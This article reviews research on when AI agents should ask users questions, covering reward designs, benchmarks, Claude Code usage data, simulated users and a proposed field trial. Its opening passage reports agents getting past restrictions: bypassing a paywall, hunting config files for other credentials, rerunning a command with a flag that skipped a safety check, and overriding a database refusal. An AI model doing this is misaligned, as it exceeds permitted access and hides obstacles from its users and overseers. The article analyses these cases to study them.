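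Getting past a restriction without permission is one way of asking too little. Claude could have reported that the data was behind a paywall and let someone decide whether to pay or do without it. In an automated test there may have been nobody to answer, but Claude could still have stopped. A confidence threshold for checking in wouldn't have helped, because Claude may have been right that the data would be useful but still lacked permission to get it that way.

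The auto mode incident log contains similar behaviour from coding work. One agent got an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Another reran a command that had failed a safety check, using an option that skipped the check. Auto mode would now block both actions, but the user still wouldn't hear about the original obstacle unless the agent mentioned it or kept getting blocked.

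In the deletion job, the obstacle may be the most useful information the agent gets. Suppose the database blocks the deletion of some accounts because they have unpaid invoices, and the employee forgot to mention those customers. The block is the agent's best chance of finding out about them, and it loses that chance if it finds an override and uses it.

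## Training agents to time their check-ins

An agent that overrides the database's refusal and finishes the job may be doing what its training rewarded. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on finishing the task, a successful override gets the full score, and stopping to ask the user about the refusal adds nothing to it.

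### What a score for success alone teaches

If every training task has complete instructions, asking a question can't raise the score, because the user has nothing to add, and it may lower the score by using up one of a limited number of steps. The model learns not to ask questions, and it will probably guess when a real user leaves something out. Adding incomplete tasks helps only if guesses usually fail, because, as Elfeki and colleagues point out, an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked.

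Suppose every training task is missing information the agent needs, and a simulated user answers any number of questions without penalty. Asking then beats acting whenever the user is more likely to be right than the agent. If the user is always right, the agent does best by asking about everything it isn't certain of, including the format of the report. Mixing in complete tasks doesn't fix this, because questions carry no penalty there either.

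### Putting a price on questions

The general remedy is to subtract a price *λ* for each question:

reward = task result − *λ* × (number of questions).

If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the agent should ask when a question raises its chance of success by more than *λ*. If the user is always right, this means asking when *p* < 1 − *λ*, which is the earlier ask threshold with *λ* in place of *c*/*L*. Raising *λ* from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 95% to 50%.

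The right penalty for asking a question, *λ*, therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a question takes 5 minutes, *λ* should be 0.5 when a mistake wastes 10 minutes and about 0.008 when it wastes 600. A model trained with one fixed penalty learns the same threshold for asking in both cases. Designers can avoid this by making the reward for the task result reflect how much harm a failure does, or by varying the penalty and telling the model its current value.

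In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty for asking the user a question. One model played a user with a particular meaning in mind. Another played the assistant, which could answer at once, give answers for several possible meanings, or ask one question first. The reward was the answer's accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty of 0, 2 or 20 points for a question and a further penalty for each word of the assistant's answer. The assistant's prompt stated both penalties.

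In a single conversation, a lucky guess can earn a higher reward than a sensible question. Berant and colleagues therefore sampled many conversations for each query and averaged the reward for each course of action over all the query's possible meanings. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed the course of action with the highest average.

The table shows how often models asked for clarification on AmbigQA, a set of short questions that often have more than one meaning. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has could refer to the men's or women's team.

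| Model | Question is free | Costs 2 points | Costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, after this training | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% |

Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, learned to ask fewer questions as the penalty for asking increased, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties that weren't used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite of what its prompt called for. Newer models may respond better to a stated penalty.

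It is easier to train an assistant to ask at the right rate than to drop the right questions. Berant and colleagues identified the AmbigQA queries for which raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked. The trained model made the correct change on only 45% of these queries, and on 62% in a second test with financial documents. A user who raises the penalty will get fewer questions, but often not the most useful ones. The assistant could ask questions only before it answered, so this training covers whether to ask but not when.

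### Paying for good questions

For their experiment on HiL-Bench, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded the questions themselves. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model from 2025, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, running the experiment once with database tasks and once with coding tasks. Ask-F1 gives a single number at the end of an attempt, which tells the model little about which questions were good, so they split it into smaller rewards:

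- +0.3 for each question that uncovers a new blocker;
- −0.1 for each question that misses or repeats an earlier one;
- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the agent uncovered, from 0 to 1.

Solving the task earns nothing. This is less strange than it sounds, because an agent can't solve a HiL-Bench task without uncovering every blocker.

Suppose a question has a probability *h* of uncovering a new blocker. Its expected reward, before counting the final one, is

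0.3*h* − 0.1(1 − *h*) = 0.4*h* − 0.1,

which is positive when *h* is above 25%. The per-question reward therefore favours asking whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 25%, whatever is at stake. The final reward lowers this cutoff because each new blocker adds to the agent's coverage. In a task with five blockers, a hit is worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the cutoff falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. For an agent that already scores 80%, Ask-F1 sets a stricter cutoff of 40%.

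In the deletion job, which has five blockers, suppose a question has a 10% chance of revealing that customers with unpaid invoices must be kept. Asking it takes 5 minutes and saves an average of 60, but its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.04. A second question has a 50% chance of settling a detail that would save one minute. It saves only half a minute on average, but its expected reward is +0.2. Training on this reward would teach the agent to ask the second question and skip the more useful first one.

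The designers could correct this by giving a reward of *L* − *c* for a hit and a penalty of *c* for a miss, which moves the cutoff to *c*/*L*. If a question takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask about a mistake that would waste 600 minutes when the chance of a hit is above 0.8%, and about one that would waste 10 minutes when the chance is above 50%. HiL-Bench's reward of 0.3 for a hit and penalty of 0.1 for a miss are right only if missing a blocker wastes exactly four times as much time as a question takes.

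The training did improve the model on tasks it hadn't seen.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | about 30% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 21% | about 12% | 1% | 7% |

Both precision and recall rose, so the model wasn't simply asking more questions. But with 30 test tasks, the increase in solved coding tasks is about two. The best models of late 2026 also score far higher on HiL-Bench, so the experiment matters mainly as a test of the reward.

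Training on the other kind of task produced a little under half of the improvement in Ask-F1. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, not just habits suited to databases or code. A simpler explanation for at least part of the transfer is that the model learned only to use the asking tool and keep its questions narrow. That would help on both kinds of task, since both have the same tool, the same simulated user and at least three blockers per task. Better instructions alone greatly improved Codex's performance on HiL-Bench, which suggests that willingness to ask matters a lot. Testing the trained model on tasks with no missing information would show whether it had learned to tell when a question is needed, but HiL-Bench has no such tasks.

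### Penalizing early answers

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math and medical questions that left out important facts. A second model compared each reply with a list of the missing facts and assigned the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers at a turn meant for gathering information | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing facts | −0.8 |
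| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1 |
| Gives the right answer at the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer at the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking at the last turn | −2 |

On new questions with missing facts, the share of correct answers rose from 33% to 62%. Of the conversations in which the model gave an answer, it had obtained every missing fact in 21% before training and 68% afterwards.

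The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. Before training, it directly answered every clear request in a separate set of user requests, but afterwards it did so for only 62.5% of them. All the published rates for clear requests are multiples of one-eighth, so the set probably contained just eight, and the drop would be three requests. The result is still unsurprising, because the reward deducts 0.8 for a pointless question and 2 for an early answer. During the early turns, the model therefore scores better by asking something, even with no chance of a hit.

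The accuracy figures also call for some caution. Zhao and colleagues trained a second version of the model to correct users' false claims. It scored 99.2% on ordinary medical exam questions, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. These questions included all the necessary information, so the increase can't come from asking better questions. The same judge model supplied the rewards in training and the scores in testing, so the trained model may have learned what that judge accepts.

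This reward does depend on order, because it penalizes answering before asking. But the model does no other work between turns, so it can't learn to explore before asking or to ask before a particular action.

### Learning the rule without the probability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B with worked examples instead of rewards. The response in each example used the accuracy from the hint to calculate whether acting or asking had the lower expected cost. The examples covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, and a mistake cost between 2 and 50 times as much as a question.

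Afterwards, the model chose correctly between acting and asking in at least 98% of cases on every test that included the hint. This was also true for film preferences, which were not in the training examples. Without the hint, it chose correctly in about 84% of the loan and hotel cases.

The model doesn't judge its own accuracy well, despite that 84%. When it had no accuracy figure to read, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, the model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 95%. With its invented figures it therefore asks, which is usually right. If a mistake is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, so the model acts, which is also usually right. But if a mistake is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, close to the invented figures. In that case the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a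 coin toss.

So the model learned to apply the ask threshold to a probability it was given. The experiment didn't test whether training can teach a model to estimate that probability, since none of the examples required this.

Training could reward an agent for accurately estimating its chance of being right. Suppose the agent states this chance as *x*, then receives a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if it is right and *x*² if it is wrong. If its true chance is *p*, its average penalty is lowest when it states *x* = *p*. The agent would still have to learn from tasks like the ones it will do.

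### Rewarding what happens later

The value of a question often appears several turns after the user answers it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates this value by simulation. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward combines the task result with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation is, minus a penalty for the amount of text. Asking a question adds no penalty beyond the one for the text the user has to read and write.

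Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model given only a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The trained model passed 13.0% of coding problems, versus 11.0% for the prompted model, and solved 16.5% of mathematics problems, versus 12.5%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used models without this training.

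This method rewards timing indirectly, because a question that prevents three rounds of corrections scores better than the same question asked after them. But Wu and colleagues tested only simulations that looked one to three turns ahead. A simulation that short, started at step 12 of the deletion job, would end long before step 40. The interactivity rating also poorly suits an agent working alone. It suits someone writing a document with the model, but the employee in the meeting wants as little interaction as the job allows.

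*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to training the timing of check-ins directly. Its agent did simulated household errands, such as finding an object that someone might have moved. At any step, the agent could ask a stronger model to choose the next action. It received a reward of 1 for success and lost *r* for each request.

They first ran the agent on 1,000 training tasks, brought in help at random steps and recorded what followed. They also trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each situation. With these records, they could calculate the best decision in every recorded situation for any value of *r*, without running the agent again. Finally, they trained a model to imitate those decisions.

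Ignoring a discount for later steps, the value of a situation is

*V* = *S* − *r* × *M*,

where *S* is the probability of eventual success and *M* is the expected number of requests from that point on. The agent should request help if the increase in *S* is greater than *r* times the increase in *M*. Suppose a request now would raise the chance of success by 20 points and would make half of one later request unnecessary on average. The expected number of requests then rises by only 0.5, so the request is worthwhile if *r* is below 0.4. An agent that ignored the later saving would make the request only if *r* were below 0.2.

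| When the agent got help | Tasks completed | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At about one step in ten, at random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When its estimated chance of success was low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained timing, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained timing, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained timing, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With one request per task, an agent trained to time its requests for help completed eight more of the 40 test tasks (20 percentage points) than an agent that asked when success looked unlikely.

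Agents that asked for help when their chances of success were worst did no better than agents that asked at random. Min and colleagues found that the help improved the situation briefly, but then the weaker agent took over, got stuck and asked again. The agent needed help at the steps where help would change the outcome, which weren't always the steps where its chances were worst. Asking whenever confidence drops below a fixed level has the same weakness.

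Several differences make the method hard to apply to check-ins. The helper took over for a single step, whereas a user's definition of "inactive" stays useful for the rest of the job. Help also arrived at once and carried the same penalty at every step, but an employee in a meeting may reply late and find the interruption more disruptive. The calculation relies on seeing the same situations repeatedly, and a long coding job almost never returns to exactly the same state.

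### Training for long coding tasks

Some work from 2026 trains models to ask questions about realistic software projects, but not to decide when to ask them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate coding agent. The model received higher rewards for questions that a user could answer and that concerned the kinds of information most closely linked to success. Error messages had the strongest link, although the ranking was statistically uncertain.

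With this model asking the questions, the coding agent solved 36.8% of the incomplete tasks, about the same as with GPT-5. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The reward partly reflects what is at stake, unlike HiL-Bench's flat 0.3. But the model asked all its questions before the coding began, so it didn't learn when to ask. *CONTRA* involves no training and leaves the effects over longer development sessions to future work.

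None of these experiments trains an agent to choose the right time to ask a question during a long coding task. The general reward could teach this without a bonus for good timing if the training tasks include mistakes that are hard to undo and the task result reflects the damage.

In the deletion job, there is again a 30% chance that the agent misread "inactive", and replies are right 90% of the time at step 12 and 98% of the time at step 39.

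| When the agent asks | Average loss (minutes) | HiL-Bench's reward for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12 | 5 + 0.1 × 600 = 65 | +0.3 |
| Step 39 | 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.02 × 600 = 20 | +0.3 |
| Step 41 | 5 + 0.3 × 600 = 185 | +0.3 |
| Never | 0.3 × 600 = 180 | 0 |

An agent trained to reduce the average loss would learn to ask at step 39. HiL-Bench gives the same reward for asking at any of the three steps, even though asking at step 41 is worse than never asking.

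Learning this from a single score after 60 steps would be slow, because the score doesn't identify which of the 60 choices caused it. Trainers could save a copy of the database and the agent's work at step 12, then run the job from there many times, with the agent asking its question at different points. They would also need to vary how much time a question takes, for example 5 minutes when the simulated employee is in a meeting and 1 minute at their desk. If the simulated employee always replies instantly, the agent won't learn to send a question early and work on something else until the answer comes.

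## How deployed agents and simulated users compare with benchmark conditions

Most results on check-ins come from prepared tasks and simulated users, so they are useful to a real employee only if agents and people behave much the same way outside the tests.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the deployments it examined as case studies had no benchmark set. Their developers relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly give each user one of two versions of the agent.

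Ratings from real users can contradict benchmark results. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), Chen, Malhotra and colleagues collected ratings from people using different models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 (both 2025 models) on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 for four of seven kinds of task. Users rated the agent's work as a whole, so the difference may have had nothing to do with check-ins.

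### Check-ins in Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code and the agents that other companies build with its public API. For Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns each lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes in late September 2025. Most turns are too short for the user to go to a meeting. But a 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones, so long turns make up a larger share of the agent's working time than of its turns.

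People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic explains that experienced users step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This is plausible, because someone who has turned off approvals can stop a bad action only by interrupting. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have quit before their 750th session.

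The approval rates may also have changed since then, because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an option between approving every action and skipping all approvals.

The study also lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped and why users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical context it lacked | 32% |
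| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most tests of underspecified tasks create vague or incomplete requests, which account for only 13% of these stops. Claude stopped nearly three times as often to offer a choice of approaches. Some of those choices probably arose from gaps in the instructions, but Claude could perhaps have made others without asking. An earlier question might have prevented some interruptions in which users supplied context, but not those in which they corrected an ordinary mistake.

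Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its uncertainty, but the rate doesn't show whether the questions were well timed. In the deletion job, a question about "inactive" at step 41 would raise the rate as much as one at step 12. Complex tasks also tend to have more steps, so Claude may not have asked more often per step. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also notes that the rate may be affected by features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude prepares a plan before changing anything.

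Anthropic examined about a million individual API actions and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions occurred independently at this rate, 38% of 60-step jobs would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the share of jobs affected, but that share could still be well above 0.8%. Anthropic couldn't measure it because it couldn't link the API actions into whole jobs.

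Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in people trusting that product with more work. A Claude model also made the classifications, such as how complex each task was, why Claude stopped and whether an action was irreversible. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, although they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. If Claude missed an ambiguity while working, it might miss it again when classifying the session, and the study would then undercount the questions Claude should have asked.

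### Newer usage data

*SWE-chat* provides evidence from outside the companies that develop the models. By September 2026, its Stanford researchers had collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for new Claude Code users. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in other ways, such as by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. One turn in a thousand lasted almost an hour.

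The researchers also say that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, because Claude could ask more often than users interrupt and still ask in only a small share of turns. About 69% of the researchers' data comes from Claude Code, so the two studies largely concern the same product. The users all chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Pushback from users also doesn't always mean the agent asked too few questions, since an agent with complete instructions can still write code that fails.

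A later study by Anthropic, covering sessions up to April 2026, found that a typical session had about four turns. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12.

In practice, users often return with another instruction after the agent has taken about 10 actions. The agent can ask a question at that point without causing an extra interruption. A benchmark that gives one instruction and leaves the agent to work until the end doesn't include these opportunities. It is closer to the deletion job, which is much less common.

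### Where simulated users differ from people

A typical simulated user answers at once, knows the answer, never gets tired and never changes its mind, and each of these traits makes checking in look easier than it is.

Suppose one agent sends three questions together and another sends them one at a time, waiting for each reply. With a simulated user who replies instantly, both agents finish at about the same time. If a real employee takes 20 minutes to notice each message, the first agent waits 20 minutes and the second waits an hour.

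*Knowledge.* The employee may never have considered whether a customer who pays but doesn't log in is inactive, whereas a simulated user has the answer from the start.

A simulated user can read the fiftieth approval request as carefully as the first, so tests with simulated users can't show whether needless requests make people careless.

*SWE-chat* classifies users as changing their goals in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. An answer that was right early in a session may therefore be out of date later.

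In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every case, and it completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Simulated customers tended to cooperate more than people and supply more information at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer would add an email address, order number and date. An agent that doesn't ask for missing details would do better with the simulated customer. Simulated customers also differed from people in style. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

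Making a simulated user more realistic takes more than telling it to behave like a person. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5 mini based on their findings about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent also succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

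*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, the same study found that simulated users represent some demographic and dialect groups better than others.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison is also partly artificial, because the participants were playing customers and had no booking or refund at stake. The researchers warn that the results may not extend to coding. A programmer supervising an agent can see its files and test its work, which a customer can't do.

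Automatic scoring can also disagree with people. When the benchmark scored a conversation as a failure, participants judged it successful 70.6% of the time. When it scored one as a success, they judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because the agent correctly refused a request that company policy didn't allow, but the scores still can't replace asking users what they thought.

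### How much the simulated user volunteers

The simulated user's openness can affect the results more than the method under test. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 on 60 airline, retail and phone-support tasks, twice each, with two sets of instructions for the simulated user. One set made users guarded, so they disclosed only what the agent asked for. Users following the other set, the benchmark's original instructions, also revealed details gradually, but agents needed less of their attention.

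When the simulated users were guarded, limiting GPT-6 Astra to one optional question lowered its success rate from 78.3% to 58.3%. When the simulated users had their original instructions, the same limit lowered it only from 88.3% to 85.8%. A company choosing an interruption budget could therefore conclude that the limit does serious harm or almost none, depending on how the researchers instructed the simulated users.

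The benefit of reviewing each question against a record of the user's earlier answers also depended on openness. The table shows how many percentage points this review added to the success rate.

| Model and limit | Guarded users | Original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one question | +11.7 | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, two questions | −1.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4.1, one question | +8.3 | +7.5 |
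| GPT-4.1, two questions | +11.7 | −1.7 |

The 11.7-point gain for GPT-6 Astra is a difference of 14 runs out of 120, while the 2.5-point loss is a difference of only three and could easily be chance. The pattern is also inconsistent: when GPT-4.1 could ask one question, the review helped it under both sets of instructions. The results are better evidence that users' openness matters than that review harms agents whose users are forthcoming.

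Zhang and colleagues say that neither kind of user is known to be more realistic, and they recommend testing agents with both. The same person could resemble either kind at different times. The employee might define "inactive" and add that customers with unpaid invoices must stay when replying from their desk, but reply only "no purchase" while in the meeting.

### Benchmarks built from real sessions

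*SWE-Together* bases its simulated users on recorded conversations between programmers and agents. After each agent turn, the simulated user considers what the original user wanted and what had prompted them to speak. It stays silent by default but can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something outside the conversation.

The benchmark's correction score counts each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler hint as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average score of 1.38, while MiniMax 2.7 solved 40% with an average of 2.17. The score reflects some of the work that silent mistakes create for users. But it doesn't separate mistakes that a question would have prevented from ordinary coding errors, so it can't show whether an agent asked too little.

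To test the simulation, four people looked at pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated conversations were therefore convincing, but this doesn't show that an agent would succeed as often with the original users as with simulated ones.

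The tasks are also highly selected. The researchers kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, leaving out those whose main result depended on things such as live services, private credentials or deploying software. Sessions also needed clear goals and results that could be checked. A vague instruction to delete accounts from a live database would almost certainly not qualify, so the benchmark omits much of the work in which a badly timed check-in does the most harm. Its simulated users also can't interrupt the agent during a turn.

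*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its simulated user on the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, someone who writes short messages and corrects details until satisfied. The simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals requirements one at a time. On 75 coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% with complete instructions and 26.7% with this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

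The agent failed mainly for reasons other than asking too few questions. About a third of the causes identified were requirements the agent had received and forgotten, and another third were technical mistakes. In about 12%, the simulated user never mentioned the requirement, so the test was probably at fault.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user who supplied requirements when the agent asked. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% in the matching runs with the more demanding user, a difference of only five tasks. The conversations differed much more clearly, averaging 3.6 exchanges with the neutral user and 6.9 with the demanding one. The number of check-ins in a test therefore depends heavily on the simulated user's personality.

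### A field trial of check-in timing

None of these studies randomly varies when an agent asks a question and measures the effect on a person with other work to do. The developers of a coding agent could do this with a field trial.

Whenever the agent noticed a gap, it would record its best guess and its estimated probability of being right. The software would then randomly set the ask threshold to, say, 0.70 or 0.90. If the agent's estimate was 0.80, it would act under the lower threshold and ask under the higher one. Estimates below 0.70 or above 0.90 would lead to the same decision under both, so only gaps with estimates between the two thresholds would be informative. Because the agent records its estimate before the random draw, these gaps should be similar on average in the two threshold groups.

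When the agent asked a question, the software would also randomly either send it immediately or hold it until the agent needed the answer. This would separate the effect of timing from the effect of asking. Irreversible actions, such as the deletion at step 40, would always require approval because the experiment should not risk losing customer records.

The trial would record three things for each contested gap:

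- **Response delay:** how long the user took to reply, and how much of that time the agent spent idle.
- **Rework:** what the agent or user had to undo or redo because of a wrong guess or a late answer, including corrections made in the following days.
- **The user's judgement:** whether each question was worth the interruption, whether each silent guess was right, and whether the agent should have asked about it.

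It is important to show users the guesses the agent made without asking them, because ordinary logs can't be used to tell which ones were wrong. This would also show how well calibrated the agent's estimates were. Response delay doesn't include the time users take to get back into their own work, so a smaller group could agree to let the software record when they return to it.

Many users wouldn't answer the questions about their experience. In the OpenHands study, only about 5% of interactions received a rating. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training a model to predict the missing ratings, then correcting its predictions:

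estimated average = average rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where *λ* sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose users give an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the others. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.1 + (3.9 − 4.2) = 3.8. This method narrowed the range of uncertainty by nearly 40% on average. It relies on rated and unrated sessions being otherwise similar, though, and a user whom the agent has annoyed may be less likely to leave a rating.

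A large product could find enough users for this trial. Suppose contested gaps lead to rework 10% of the time under one threshold and 8% under the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02², or 3,300 gaps. If one task in five contains a contested gap, the two groups together need about 33,000 tasks. Chen and colleagues' study covered more than 36,000 sessions. But if users rated only 5% of the gaps, the trial would have about 330 direct judgements, so it could measure rework much more precisely than users' opinions.

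Changing the threshold at every gap would hide some long-term effects. People who are used to frequent questions may write less careful instructions, while those whose agent seldom asks may learn to give more detail at the start. A second part of the trial should therefore keep each user's threshold fixed for a month.

The researchers could then repeat the tasks with simulated users and see whether the same threshold worked best. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to test whether the ranking of agents holds. If the best threshold were lower with simulated users than with real ones, developers would know that agents tuned on simulated users ask too little.
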